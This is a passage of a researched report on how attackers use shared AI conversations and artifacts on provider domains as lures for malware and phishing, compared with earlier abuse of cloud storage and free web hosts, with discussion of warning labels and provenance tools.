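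Shared chats turned up in search results again on the last weekend of July 2026, when members of a Reddit forum about Claude found that a particular Google search produced a long list of them, along with artifacts, according to *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). Some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses. One chat labeled "shared by Anthropic" contained explicit text that Anthropic's policy forbids. The label probably came from a user's display name, like "Apple Support" on the fake installation guides.

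The likely cause was a conflict between two instructions a site can give search engines. A file called robots.txt asks crawlers not to open certain addresses, while a "noindex" instruction on a page asks search engines not to list it. A crawler has to open the page to read the noindex instruction, so blocking the page in robots.txt can prevent the crawler from seeing it.

Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* reports that on July 27 claude.ai had both a robots.txt disallow rule and a noindex instruction for shared chats. The disallow rule told crawlers not to open anything under `/share/`, so Google's crawler could not see the noindex instruction. If somebody had posted a link to a chat on a public forum, Google could find the address there and list it without opening the page. To keep the chats out of Google, Anthropic would have to let the crawler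 open the pages and read the noindex instruction.

It is unclear whether the noindex instruction was there before that weekend. Several news outlets reported it was missing, and Search Engine Journal couldn't establish what Google had received earlier. Anthropic now says every shared chat carries the instruction, but that it can't guarantee every crawler will obey it.

By Monday afternoon the conversations had disappeared from Google, but Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reported that artifacts still appeared there. The robots.txt file didn't list the path for public artifacts, and Search Engine Journal didn't check whether those pages had their own noindex instruction. According to Nolan, many of the exposed chats stayed online for anyone with the link.

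The coverage of these episodes describes a loss of privacy, not malware. A page that Google lists without crawling would also make a poor lure. Google would have little information about it beyond the text of links from other sites, and so little reason to rank it highly for a search about disk space.

Criminals can get much better search exposure on a site that allows search engines to crawl it. Microsoft describes a fake GitHub repository that claimed to offer DeepSeek V4, a Chinese AI model released in April 2026. The attacker set it up within hours of the release, copied the real logo and benchmark scores, and tagged it with phrases people would use to find an installer. The repository also included a file of search text written for AI-assisted search engines.

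Four days later, the repository was Bing's top result for one search about DeepSeek's model files, ahead of the official page. On Google, the repository and two copies were three of the top four results for the same search. Microsoft saw no paid advertising. DeepSeek had published no official V4 repository on GitHub, so the fake had less competition there than a page about clearing disk space on a Mac would have.

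### Why "noindex" does not stop ads

A noindex instruction keeps a page out of the index a search engine uses for its ordinary results. Ads don't come from that index. The advertiser gives Google the page's address, and Google shows the ad to people who search for terms the advertiser chose. A shared chat can therefore be missing from the ordinary results and still appear at the top of the results page as an ad.

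A robots.txt rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't help either. Google checks the pages behind ads with a separate crawler, AdsBot, which follows only rules that name it, according to Google's list of special crawlers. The rule Search Engine Journal found on claude.ai was addressed to all crawlers.

A provider might be able to stop the ads by adding a robots.txt rule that explicitly names AdsBot and blocks it from `/share/`. Under its *Destination not crawlable* policy, Google disapproves an ad if the site's robots.txt file prevents AdsBot from opening the page, so it should then reject ads for shared conversations. Few honest users would notice, since people rarely buy ads for chat transcripts.

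This is an inference from Google's documents, and a provider would have to test it. The rule would have to name AdsBot's mobile version separately, and it would do nothing about Bing, where the FakeAgent victims found their ad. It probably wouldn't stop Google's own safety checks, because another Google crawler, pageburst, examines landing pages for safety and isn't bound by robots.txt, so Google can still read a shared chat before it approves an ad for it.

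### Were the December 2025 results ads?

The ChatGPT link in the disk-space case of December 2025 was almost certainly an ad. Much of the confusion about this comes from Huntress, which wrote that the ChatGPT and Grok links "appeared above organic results", where ads normally go, but also that such conversations were "being surfaced organically". Huntress attributed the links' position to SEO poisoning, the manipulation of a search engine's ordinary ranking, and still described the case that way in August 2026.

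But one of Huntress's own analysts called the link sponsored, and Google suspended the ad accounts involved. The Eclectic Light Company also saw the link among the ads, and said Google stopped showing the malicious sponsored links while the article was being written. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* reports that the ChatGPT link stayed up for at least half a day after Huntress published its findings.

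In the same month, according to Sophos' *進化する悪意*, attackers paid for Google ads that led to similar ChatGPT conversations. Four months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn the option to make shared conversations discoverable, which made an unpaid search listing harder to get.

The Grok link's position above the organic results suggests it was also an ad, but the other accounts describe only the ChatGPT link as sponsored.

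The address the victim's browser opened could settle such questions. When somebody clicks a Google ad, Google can add tags such as `gad_source` and `gclid` to the end of the address. Trend Micro found these tags on the claude.ai links in the campaign it studied, along with numbers that identify individual ad campaigns. An investigator who finds them in a victim's browser history can be fairly sure that the person clicked an ad.

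### Trend Micro's campaign

Trend Micro followed one campaign from April 8 to June 14, 2026. The attackers bought Google ads that impersonated Mac clean-up software and developer tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. At first the ads led to look-alike pages on GitLab Pages, but from May 6 they led almost entirely to shared chats on claude.ai. Trend Micro divides the activity into six waves. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

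| Wave | Dates | Where the ads led | Addresses | Hits | Hits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 8–13 | GitLab Pages | 18 host names | 753 | 126 |
| 2 | April 14–21 | GitLab Pages | 23 host names | 246 | 31 |
| 3 | April 22–28 | GitLab Pages | 28 host names | 652 | 93 |
| 4 | April 29–May 5 | GitLab Pages | 26 host names | 248 | 35 |
| 5 | May 6–14 | claude.ai, apart from 5 hits | at least 45 share links | 294 | 33 |
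| 6 | May 21–June 14 | claude.ai | at least 61 share links | 337 | 13 |

The first four waves drew 1,899 hits in 28 days, or about 68 a day. The last two drew 631 hits in 34 days, or about 19 a day. These data don't show that the trusted domain raised traffic.

The number of hits depends heavily on the attackers' ad spending, and Trend Micro doesn't report how often the ads appeared. Its data therefore can't show whether the move from a `gitlab.io` address to `claude.ai` made people more or less likely to click.

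Traffic also rose and fell sharply while the attackers stayed on GitLab Pages. Wave 1 had four times as many daily hits as wave 2. A single Google ad campaign brought in most of the wave 1 traffic, so one large budget may explain the peak. Wave 5, the first on claude.ai, had about the same daily traffic as waves 2 and 4.

Wave 6 stands out because Trend Micro found at least 33 new ad campaigns in it, averaging about ten hits each. The average may be low because Google suspended the ads quickly, Anthropic disabled the chats, or the attackers were running many small tests. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the chats after Trend Micro notified it, but Trend Micro gives no date for this, so the effect on the totals is unknown.

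Trend Micro reports that about two thirds of the hits came from the Asia-Pacific region, with 30.5% from Taiwan alone, and takes this as a sign of deliberate targeting. But it sees only part of the traffic. Trend Micro is based in Tokyo and probably has many customers in the region, so a campaign spread evenly around the world might look similar in its records. However, Singapore overtook Taiwan in wave 5, and India, Italy and France became more prominent. Trend Micro's customer base can't have changed much within weeks, so the attackers probably adjusted where their ads ran.

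Trend Micro bases its figure of "over 2,000 victims" on the 2,530 hits, but doesn't say how many of those visitors were infected. Some will have closed the page without running the command, and the script stopped before installing the stealer if it found a Russian keyboard layout on the Mac.

The attackers' behavior is weak evidence that the trusted domain was useful to them. They knew what they paid and what they stole, and they kept using claude.ai for more than five weeks. The domain may have made the ads look more convincing or led more visitors to run the command. But the attackers may equally have moved from GitLab because it was removing their pages, and a shared chat takes less work to replace.

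### How common the attacks are

In the December 2025 campaign that used imitation GitHub pages, the pages notified the attackers each time a visitor pressed the button that copied the malicious command. Sophos was able to read the counter of these presses, which is a better measure than page views. The count rose from 3,512 on December 15 to 18,100 on December 18.

The attackers' system used IP addresses to avoid counting the same visitor twice, though some of the clicks may still have come from researchers. Sophos points out that a person can copy a command without running it, so not every copy led to an infection. The counter also covers everyone who reached the fake GitHub pages, and some may not have come through ChatGPT. Still, 18,100 people copying a command is far more than Trend Micro's 2,530 hits over more than two months. The campaigns were different, but the gap suggests that a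 single vendor may see only a small part of an attack.

Such attacks are much rarer in Sophos's casework. According to *Fake AI, real malware*, staff tagged 86 cases as involving AI in the year to June 2026, and Sophos confirmed 34 of them. Another 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off an alarm, and 27 merely contained an AI-related word. Sophos then added four cases that its analysts had found separately.

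Of these 38 cases, 30 involved fake AI software, and 26 used Claude's name. Sophos describes only one case that involved a shared ChatGPT link. The number is low partly because Sophos's customers are organizations that pay for round-the-clock monitoring, while many of the people searching for ways to free up disk space are at home. Sophos doesn't give its total number of cases for the year, so the share that involved AI is unknown.

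Maharaj's figure that four in five victims arrived through search covers ClickFix attacks in general, most of which need not involve an AI provider's domain. It also doesn't separate ads from manipulated search results. Push's software runs in the browser, so it can't count emails that a mail filter stopped before anyone clicked. This would overstate search's share of everything attackers send, though not its share of what gets through.

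The wider trade in AI-themed lures is much larger, according to Microsoft's figures. On March 13, 2026, one run of a campaign offering a nonexistent "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" targeted more than 66,000 devices. Its victims probably came from free movie streaming sites rather than search ads. Another campaign sent up to 100,000 fake emails about ChatGPT payments in a single day. A third, in April, sent fake notices about Claude accounts to people at more than 2,000 organizations.

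None of these three campaigns depended on a page published on an AI provider's domain. Their figures are also in different units, and an email sent is a much weaker sign of harm than a command copied.

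## Earlier abuse of cloud storage, shared documents and free web hosting

Years before chatbots let users share conversations, criminals published pages on domains belonging to Google, Dropbox and GitHub. Most were phishing pages, which imitate login or payment forms to steal passwords and card details. The hosts responded in different ways, and the results suggest what AI providers can expect from similar measures.

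### Cloud storage

Storage services such as Dropbox and Google Drive let users upload files and make them public. If a file is a web page and the service delivers it as one, visitors' browsers display it like any other site. The service then works as a free web host, even if the company did not intend it to.

In March 2014 scammers hosted a fake Google login page in a public Google Drive folder, according to SC Media's *Phishing scam aimed at Google Docs, Drive users*, which drew on research by the security company Symantec. Victims got an email with the subject "Documents" and a link to the page. The form sent their passwords to a server the scammers had broken into, then opened a real Google Docs document, so victims had little reason to suspect anything. The page's address also showed HTTPS and a google.com domain, according to gHacks' *New Phishing Attack fakes Google sign in on Google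 servers*.

Later that year Symantec found a fake Dropbox login page hosted on Dropbox itself. The email linking to it claimed that a document was too big or too sensitive to attach. The page also showed the logos of several webmail services to invite people to enter those passwords too, then sent visitors to the real Dropbox login page. Some of the fake page's images loaded without encryption, a small clue that made certain browsers change the padlock or show a banner. Dropbox removed the page immediately after Symantec reported it.

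The fake login was on dropboxusercontent.com, the domain Dropbox uses for customers' files, which is separate from its main site. The separation did not prevent the attack, perhaps because the domain also begins with the company's name.

Google and Dropbox later stopped displaying users' web pages. Google (2015) announced that web hosting in Drive would end on August 31, 2016. Dropbox stopped displaying free users' pages in October 2016 and paying users' pages in September 2017, when it also disabled the old public links. People could still share files, but a fake login page stored on either service no longer opened as a working page in the browser.

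It is unclear how far abuse drove these decisions. Google said that better hosting services had become available, and Dropbox gave no reason. When a customer on the Dropbox forum asked why, a volunteer replied, "It was being abused too much," but the volunteer did not speak for the company. The change also hurt honest customers, including a paying user who wrote that most of their company's web pages relied on images in the public folder.

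An AI provider could copy this by turning off rendered pages while keeping shared conversations. That would have stopped the fake outage notice on chatgpt.com and the fake download page on claude.ai, but not the disk-space and "Apple Support" lures, which needed only text.

Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file storage for businesses, is a harder case because developers use it to run websites and apps. Its addresses end in `windows.net`, so a fake Microsoft login page stored there is on a domain that Microsoft owns. Maharaj cites the security company Pixm, which tracked more than 100 Azure Blob subdomains with phishing content in the first quarter of 2026. The count does not measure how many people fell victim, and Maharaj mentions no change by Microsoft in response.

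### Shared documents and forms

Online documents and forms give an attacker less control over design than a web page does, because the host supplies the layout and the attacker fills in the text. This is still enough control for a lure that consists of numbered steps and a command.

In January 2026, about a month after the disk-space conversations appeared on ChatGPT, the same kind of lure turned up on Google's and Medium's sites. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *More malware from Google search*, Vladyslav Kolchin of the software company Clario found imitation Apple pages linked from docs.google.com and business.google.com, as well as articles on Medium. The Eclectic Light Company found one of the Medium articles at the top of Google's sponsored results for a search about clearing a Mac's cache.

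The command again used Base64 to hide its destination, and it installed the AMOS stealer. The hidden files it left on the Mac appeared to be the same as in the December attack. So either the same criminals or people with the same tools moved from an AI provider to ordinary publishing sites within weeks and changed very little else. This suggests that the conversational format was useful to them but not essential.

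### The Google Docs worm of May 2017

The best-known attack involving Google Docs took place in May 2017, when people received an email that looked like an invitation from one of their contacts to open a Google Doc. According to Google's account in *Protecting You Against Phishing* (Risher, 2017), the link led to an app controlled by the attacker, not a hosted document. The app asked for access to the person's Google account, supposedly to open the document. If the person agreed, the app used their contact list to send the same invitation to more people.

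The app got its access through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app some access to their account without sharing their password. The attacker had registered the app with Google under the name "Google Docs", and victims approved its request on pages that, Gizmodo reported, "actually were real Google sign-in pages". Checking the address or having a strong password didn't protect them.

Google ended the campaign within an hour of detecting it. It removed the fake pages and apps and canceled the access that victims had granted. Risher said the campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of users. Gizmodo explained the widely reported total of more than one million victims by applying this percentage to Google's figure of over a billion Gmail users. Because Google said "fewer than", a million is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

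Google then changed who could ask users for access, and what users saw first:

- On May 11, 2017, Agarwal (2017), in *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users*, announced better detection of misleading app names and a manual review of apps that Google judged risky. Until the review was finished, which Google expected to take three to seven business days, ordinary users saw an error page and could not grant access.
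- In July, Google (2017) replaced the error page for newly created apps with an "unverified app" warning that users could click past.
- Google also announced a banner to identify web pages and forms that other users had made with Apps Script, its tool for small programs.

The July change partly relaxed the May rules. Under those rules, only accounts listed as an owner or editor of an app's project could use the app before Google approved it, and everyone else saw the error page. The July warning let anyone continue, which also made testing easier for developers. To slow people down, Google made them type "continue" before granting access, according to eWeek. The warning disappeared once an app passed verification. By contrast, most notices on shared AI pages appear for every reader and state that a user made the page, whether the author is a known company or a newly opened account.

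The check on names would be useful for custom assistants. The attackers behind a GPT called "Plus 5.6" and an app called "Google Docs" both borrowed a name from the company that runs the registry where it appears.

Google could clean up more easily than AI providers can because the attacker's access depended on permissions stored on Google's servers, and Google could revoke them all. If a command from a shared AI conversation installs an infostealer on someone's computer, deleting the conversation doesn't remove the malware.

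### Free websites

GitHub Pages lets programmers publish websites for free. Until April 2013 these sites had addresses ending in `github.com`, GitHub's own domain. GitHub (2013) then moved them to `github.io` for two reasons. Scripts on a user's site could write cookies for `github.com` and interfere with a visitor's GitHub session. Attackers could also have used the addresses for phishing, for example by setting up a site at `account-security.github.com` and asking visitors for their passwords.

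GitHub had no evidence that anyone had lost an account in either way. According to its *Yummy cookies across domains* (2013), the move was long planned, so this is one of the few cases in which a host acted before a well-known attack and cited inherited trust as a reason.

Phishing on GitHub Pages continued after users' sites moved to `github.io`. Phishing pages could no longer use `github.com`, but many filters still allowed the new domain, and its name still contained "github". Maharaj describes Operation HookedWing, a phishing campaign that ran for four years on GitHub Pages and on Vercel, a hosting service for developers. It compromised more than 500 organizations and used over 100 GitHub Pages addresses before anyone described it publicly.

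GitLab Pages, which the attackers in Trend Micro's campaign used before they moved to claude.ai, works in much the same way.

Google Sites hosts users' pages on Google's main domain, at `sites.google.com`, even though Google recognized the danger of mixing users' files with its own early on. Google (2012) explained that it had moved some high-risk content to other domains, mostly `googleusercontent.com`. Its concern was that a malicious file might attack Google's applications or steal login cookies, which the separate domains prevented. A page that only displays a false message can stay on google.com without posing that particular risk.

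The Next Web once asked Google about a way to put phishing pages on google.com through iGoogle, Google's customizable start page. Google replied that this violated its policies but was not a vulnerability, and that it would remove the content. OpenAI gave Eye Security a similar answer about phishing through ChatGPT's canvas in 2026. Treating the problem as a policy matter is defensible, but protection then depends on how fast the company finds the pages. Attackers have since used Google Sites to host both the fake Codex guide and the page behind the "Plus 5.6" assistant.

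Site builders such as Weebly and Webflow let people design a website without writing code and usually offer a free address on the builder's domain. Interisle, a consulting firm that studies internet abuse, describes how free addresses work on Vercel in *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025). When somebody with a free account starts a project, Vercel puts the project's name in front of `vercel.app`, so phishers choose the name they want victims to see. They obtained hundreds of addresses aimed at users of the cryptocurrency exchange PancakeSwap, many of which included the exchange's name.

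Some phishing kits, the ready-made software that criminals use to run fake sites, can sign up for such addresses automatically, so a host that removes pages one at a time will fall behind. Interisle recommends that hosts limit how many accounts a person can open in a short period and, when they find one account used for phishing, suspend all the others connected to the same phisher.

Some of these hosts now also offer AI page builders. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) mentions that Vercel's tool, v0, can create near copies of a brand's pages with working login forms. Tas had to paste Gemini's login page into ChatGPT to get a convincing one, while a phisher can both build and host a page with Vercel.

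### Are these pages harder to catch?

The main academic comparison is *Phishing in the Free Waters* (Saha Roy, Unique and Nilizadeh, 2023), which first appeared as *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022). The researchers built FreePhish, a system to find phishing pages made with free site builders and shared on Twitter and Facebook. Between November 2022 and May 2023 it found 31,405 such pages on 17 services, including Google Sites, GitHub Pages, Weebly and Wix. The researchers compared them with an equal number of phishing sites on attackers' own domains.

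Blocklists and browser protections caught a significantly smaller share of the pages on free hosts, and took longer to catch them. The team also reported the pages to the hosting companies. Some companies removed them, but several others were slow to act or never did. Twitter and Facebook were also slow to remove the posts that linked to the pages, or never removed them. The sample contains only links posted on two social networks, so it leaves out pages that people reached by email or search ads.

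A plausible reason for the gap is that investigators normally judge a phishing site partly by who registered its domain, when they did so and where its server is, and on a free host most of this information describes the hosting company. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a collection of evidence about phishing sites for research, therefore compares registration and server data only for sites outside free hosting. The researchers still consider the full address, page code and screenshots useful for both kinds. Saha Roy and colleagues also released a free browser extension to block phishing on free hosts.

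All of this should also apply to AI pages. For example, a domain's registration date doesn't indicate whether a conversation shared an hour ago on chatgpt.com is malicious.

Pages on free subdomains are also harder to remove. If a criminal registers a domain, both the registrar and the hosting company can take the page offline. According to Interisle, only the provider can do this effectively on a free subdomain, and most providers respond slowly because dealing with abuse costs money. Interisle thinks some have accepted the abuse as a side effect of making sign-up easy.

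### How much phishing uses free hosts

Interisle counts phishing attacks from four sources, including the blocklist publisher Spamhaus. It defines an attack as a phishing site aimed at a particular brand, so one attack may have thousands of victims or none. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) continues the series. The shares below are calculated from the published totals.

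| Period | Attacks on free subdomains | Share of all phishing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023–April 2024 | 454,948 | 24% |
| May 2024–April 2025, Interisle's 2025 report | 256,026 | 13% |
| May 2024–April 2025, 2026 comparison | 202,585 | 10% |
| May 2025–April 2026 | 432,990 | 10% |
| May–July 2026 | 102,947 | 7% |

The 2026 comparison doesn't explain why the two figures for the year to April 2025 differ. By its count, phishing attacks hosted on free subdomains more than doubled in the following year, but so did phishing as a whole, so their share barely changed. The Cybercrime Information Center recorded a lower share in the latest quarter. Most phishers still use domains they registered or took over.

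The sharp fall before that came almost entirely from Google, mainly its Blogger service. Interisle counted 258,347 attacks on Google's free subdomains in its 2024 study and 30,703 in its 2025 study, but doesn't explain the drop. Google may have improved its defenses, phishers may have left for other reasons, or the sources may have reported fewer of the pages.

Outside Google, the total rose by about 15%. GitHub's count went from 11,485 to 20,211, Vercel's from 5,663 to 21,442 and Webflow's from 3,067 to 33,418. Cloudflare, which offers several hosting services, had the highest count at 43,857, up from 10,057. Interisle reports this as a 157% rise, but by its own counts the number more than quadrupled. Part of the increase may come from phishers who left Google, though the data don't track individual phishers.

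The Cybercrime Information Center's quarterly counts of attacks on free subdomains vary widely. It counted 48,126 from February to April 2025 and 105,785 in the next three months. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that Matthew Harris of OpSec Security also saw a rise in phishing on free hosting platforms around then. The Center's count then reached 163,341 for November 2025 to January 2026 and fell to 95,769 for February to April 2026. A single large campaign, or a change in one of the sources, could produce swings of this size.

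None of these figures would include a malicious shared conversation. Interisle counts providers that give each customer a subdomain. Its list for Google includes Blogger but not Google Sites or Google Docs, where users' pages are paths on Google's own address. Pages at `chatgpt.com/share/…` have the same form. The figures are also for phishing, whereas most of the AI cases involved malware. They therefore understate the abuse of trusted domains and can't show whether AI pages are a large or small part of it.

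### Do stricter sign-ups help?

Interisle has better evidence on this for domain names than for hosting accounts. The combined number of phishing domains per 10,000 registered was 2.2 for 30 domain endings that only members of a particular community can use, and 320.5 for 25 newer endings. Phishing on newer endings is concentrated almost entirely in those that sell to anyone.

A gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain unless the rules played some part, but they are probably not the only cause. Community endings are small, and phishers have little use for a name that few people recognize. Price also matters, since the new endings that sold names for less than $2 generally had the highest scores.

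A free chatbot account is closer to the open endings, because almost anyone can get one and publish a conversation within minutes.

### How AI pages compare

The removal column describes single documented cases, except for site builders, where it summarizes what Saha Roy and colleagues found. It doesn't give typical removal speeds.

| Host | Cost to publish | Control over appearance | What readers see of the author | Domain shown | Removal |
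|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox pages, until 2017 | Free | Full | Nothing from the host | Dropbox's domain for user files | Immediately after a report |
| Azure Blob Storage | A Microsoft cloud account | Full | An account name in the address | `windows.net` | Unknown |
| Google Docs, Forms and Sites | Free | Google's layouts; Sites can also load outside content | Varies; some pages carry a notice | `google.com` | Unknown |
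| GitHub Pages, GitLab Pages | Free | Full | An account name in the address | `github.io`, `gitlab.io` | One operation on GitHub Pages and Vercel lasted four years |
| Site builders | Free | Full | A name the user chose, in the address | The builder's, such as `webflow.io` | Prompt at some, slow or never at others |
| Shared AI conversation | Usually free | Text in the chatbot's format | No name on ChatGPT or Gemini; a name the user chose on Claude | `chatgpt.com`, `claude.ai` | After a report; time unknown |
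| AI rendered page | Free or paid plan | Nearly full, below the provider's notice or buttons | Usually a notice that a user made it | Often the provider's main domain | 16 hours after a report |
| Custom GPT | No new ones from personal accounts | Name, icon and replies | The name the builder chose | `chatgpt.com` | A second GPT was still online two days after its discovery |

AI pages are little cheaper for criminals than the older services and give them little more control. The domain is a bigger difference. GitHub, GitLab and most site builders keep users' pages off the company's main domain, while shared conversations on ChatGPT and Claude are on the same domain where people log in. Google Sites is the closest older equivalent.

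A shared conversation can also pass for the provider's own advice, unlike a file on Dropbox or an article on Medium. Readers would not mistake the file for advice from Dropbox, and they know that some person wrote the article, even if the name is false.

Scammers used providers' own products as bait before AI products existed to imitate. In 2014 they hosted a fake Google login page on Google and a fake Dropbox login page on Dropbox, and the 2017 worm used the name Google Docs. But those victims already had accounts, and the scammers had to email them an excuse to log in. Many of the people who saw the fake Atlas guide, the Claude Code chats and the FakeAgent artifact had searched for the product by name because they wanted to install it. They expected to download something and perhaps paste a command, so the criminals only had to buy an ad for that search.

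Google and Dropbox could drop web hosting because most people used them to store files. AI providers are unlikely to solve the problem the same way, because building a working page and showing it to others is part of what they sell. They are adding web hosting, with ChatGPT Sites at OpenAI and Grok Build at xAI. OpenAI and xAI have put these newer pages on separate domains, as GitHub did in 2013, although shared conversations are still on their main domains.

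## What labels and provenance can tell the reader

The provider controls the frame around a page and can use it to show who made the page, which the address and padlock do not show. Providers' notices differ in wording and position, and only Gemini's is known to require a click. The descriptions below date from different months between December 2025 and late 2026, and providers may have changed the wording since.

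| Published page | What the reader sees about its origin | Position | Click required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT shared conversation | "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous" | Above the chat | No |
| ChatGPT canvas | A small note that a user made the content | Top of the page | No, unless the page tries to connect to the network |
| Claude shared chat | The same kind of line, with the author's display name | Above the chat | No |
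| Claude artifact | "Content is user-generated and unverified" | Page header | No |
| Gemini Canvas app | A warning that another person made the app | A pop-up in front of the page | Yes |
| Gemini shared chat | No author name | Not documented | Not documented |
| Grok shared conversation | Unclear; reports on the December 2025 lure mention no notice | Unclear | Unclear |

An attacker can control part of the notice Anthropic displays above a shared Claude chat by choosing a misleading display name. Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* describes the July 2026 chat with the "Apple Support" badge, where Anthropic's safety banner directly above the chat read "This is a copy of a chat between Claude and Apple Support". Huntress objects that the banner presented the attacker's chosen name as fact. Anthropic could largely fix this by changing the wording, for example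 to "a user who chose the name Apple Support".

Gemini's shared chats may have a smaller version of the same weakness. Google leaves the author's name off the page but includes the name of any Gem used to make the chat. The author decides whether to include the Gem's instructions. A criminal could name a Gem after a company and hide the instructions that produced the answer, though no report describes anyone doing so.

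Anthropic added the artifact label in response to earlier phishing and ClickFix attacks, according to TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthropic's Claude.ai domain*. The label's wording is true of every public artifact, including a teacher's quiz and a fake download page. "Unverified" is also vague, and because chatbots routinely carry a reminder that they can make mistakes, a reader could take the label as another reminder to check the facts. The label includes no warning that a stranger may be impersonating Anthropic.

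The clearer advice is on help pages. Anthropic tells people to open shared artifacts only from people they trust, and to treat someone else's artifact like a file from an unknown sender. Someone who clicks an ad for the Claude app and lands on a shared artifact doesn't know it is one, so they have no reason to look up the help page.

To explain how to know that a shared link is "safe to click / authentically from OpenAI", OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* first gives the address that shared links start with. That address shows only where the page is hosted, so every lure on chatgpt.com passes the check. The FAQ also tells readers to make sure the link comes from a trusted source, but an ad on Google looks trustworthy to many people.

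### Experiments on warnings

Researchers have studied browser warnings for about twenty years and have fairly consistently found that a warning works much better if it interrupts people. In a laboratory study reported in *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent simulated phishing emails to 60 participants, and 97% fell for at least one. Of the participants who then saw an active warning, which blocked the page until they made a choice, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded the passive warning, which left the page usable.

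By this distinction, the lines on ChatGPT and Claude are passive and Gemini's pop-up is active. The comparison is imperfect because people in the experiment saw browser warnings that a page was probably fraudulent, while Gemini users see only a notice that somebody else made it, which is a weaker reason to leave.

The best field data come from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through.

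| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, contrary to the common belief that users ignore every warning. They were much more willing to click past certificate warnings, plausibly because those often appeared on honest sites with a configuration mistake, while phishing warnings appeared only on blocklisted pages. Design also matters, since Firefox remembered a user's exception by default and Chrome asked again.

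Nearly all shared pages are harmless, so a warning screen on every one would usually be a false alarm, like the certificate warning. People who open shared pages at work would learn to press Continue. A provider could avoid this by showing the screen only on riskier pages, such as those from new accounts that contain a Terminal command or a download button.

People quickly pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw permission warnings. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

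Habituation is probably a bigger problem for office workers than for the home user looking for a way to clear disk space. That person may be opening a shared conversation and seeing the warning for the first time.

A warning's position also affects how well it works. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, tested phishing warnings in an online experiment with 701 people. Warnings placed at the suspicious link reduced clicks more than a banner across the email did. The most effective version disabled the original link, so people had to click the address shown inside the warning.

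Readers often overlook advertising labels, as they do banners. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a news-style advertisement with a disclosure, and fewer than 8% recognized it as advertising. Disclosures in the middle or at the bottom of the text worked better than those at the top, which readers tended to skip.

In a shared conversation, the code block containing the command is the equivalent of the suspicious link. When the reader presses the copy button, a notice could appear there that reads "A stranger chose this command. It will download and run a program from the internet." None of these studies tested a shared AI conversation, but they all suggest that a warning line at the top of the page is one of the weakest designs.

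A warning can work even on people who don't fully understand it. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report that they failed to write a Chrome certificate warning that people would understand, but that nearly 30% more users chose the safe option. They credit this to a design that made that option visually prominent. A provider could do the same by making "Leave this page" the large button on its warning screen.

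Attackers would try to persuade readers to click through such a screen, just as the fake Atlas guide told people to grant every permission. They would have less opportunity if the warning appeared before their page, when readers had seen only the ad.

Labels can also change how readers judge pages without them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. If a provider put warnings on only some shared pages, readers might similarly assume that it had checked the others. This is a drawback of showing the warning screen only on riskier pages, and the best answer may be to also put a plain label on every shared page.

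### FakeAgent had a label

The fake Claude download page in the FakeAgent campaign carried Anthropic's standard notice. Notebookcheck described this short line of text as the only clue on the page, and it clearly didn't stop everyone.

The case doesn't show whether the label reduced harm. Huntress counted infected organizations and the page showed only a view count, so nobody knows how many visitors read the label and left. Suppose each of the page's 7,100 views was a different visitor, and 700 of them pressed the download button. Without the label, 710 might have pressed it, which would make the label almost useless, or 1,400, which would mean the label halved the number. The published figures are equally consistent with both possibilities.

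Measuring a notice's effect would require a comparison group. Anthropic or OpenAI could randomly show visitors one of several notices on all shared pages and record how many people copied a command or followed an outgoing link. When the provider later found a malicious page, it could compare those rates across the groups that had visited it. The test would not put anyone at more risk than they already face, as long as every version was at least as prominent as the current notice. No provider has published such a test.

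### How provenance tools work

A notice depends on the reader trusting the provider. Provenance tools attach evidence to the content, and software can check that evidence. Three of these tools could apply to a chat.

**Content credentials** follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The software that creates or edits a file attaches a manifest, a record of what it did. The manifest can include the name of the tool, the date and a list of edits, along with a hash of the content. The software's maker signs the record with a private key. A checking program then:

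1. computes the hash of the content again and compares it with the one in the manifest
2. checks the signature
3. checks whether the signer's certificate comes from a source it trusts.

If anyone has changed the content since it was signed, the hashes don't match. But anyone can strip the manifest from the file, and a screenshot doesn't include it, so missing credentials prove little. OpenAI has attached these credentials to images since 2024. The standard began with media files and has more recently been extended to plain text, where it is much less established.

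**A watermark** is a statistical pattern in the words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, a secret key and the previous token determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the model is made slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

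Let *T* be the number of tokens, *G* the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary that is green. Ordinary text should contain about γ*T* green tokens, and the test measures how far the count is above that:

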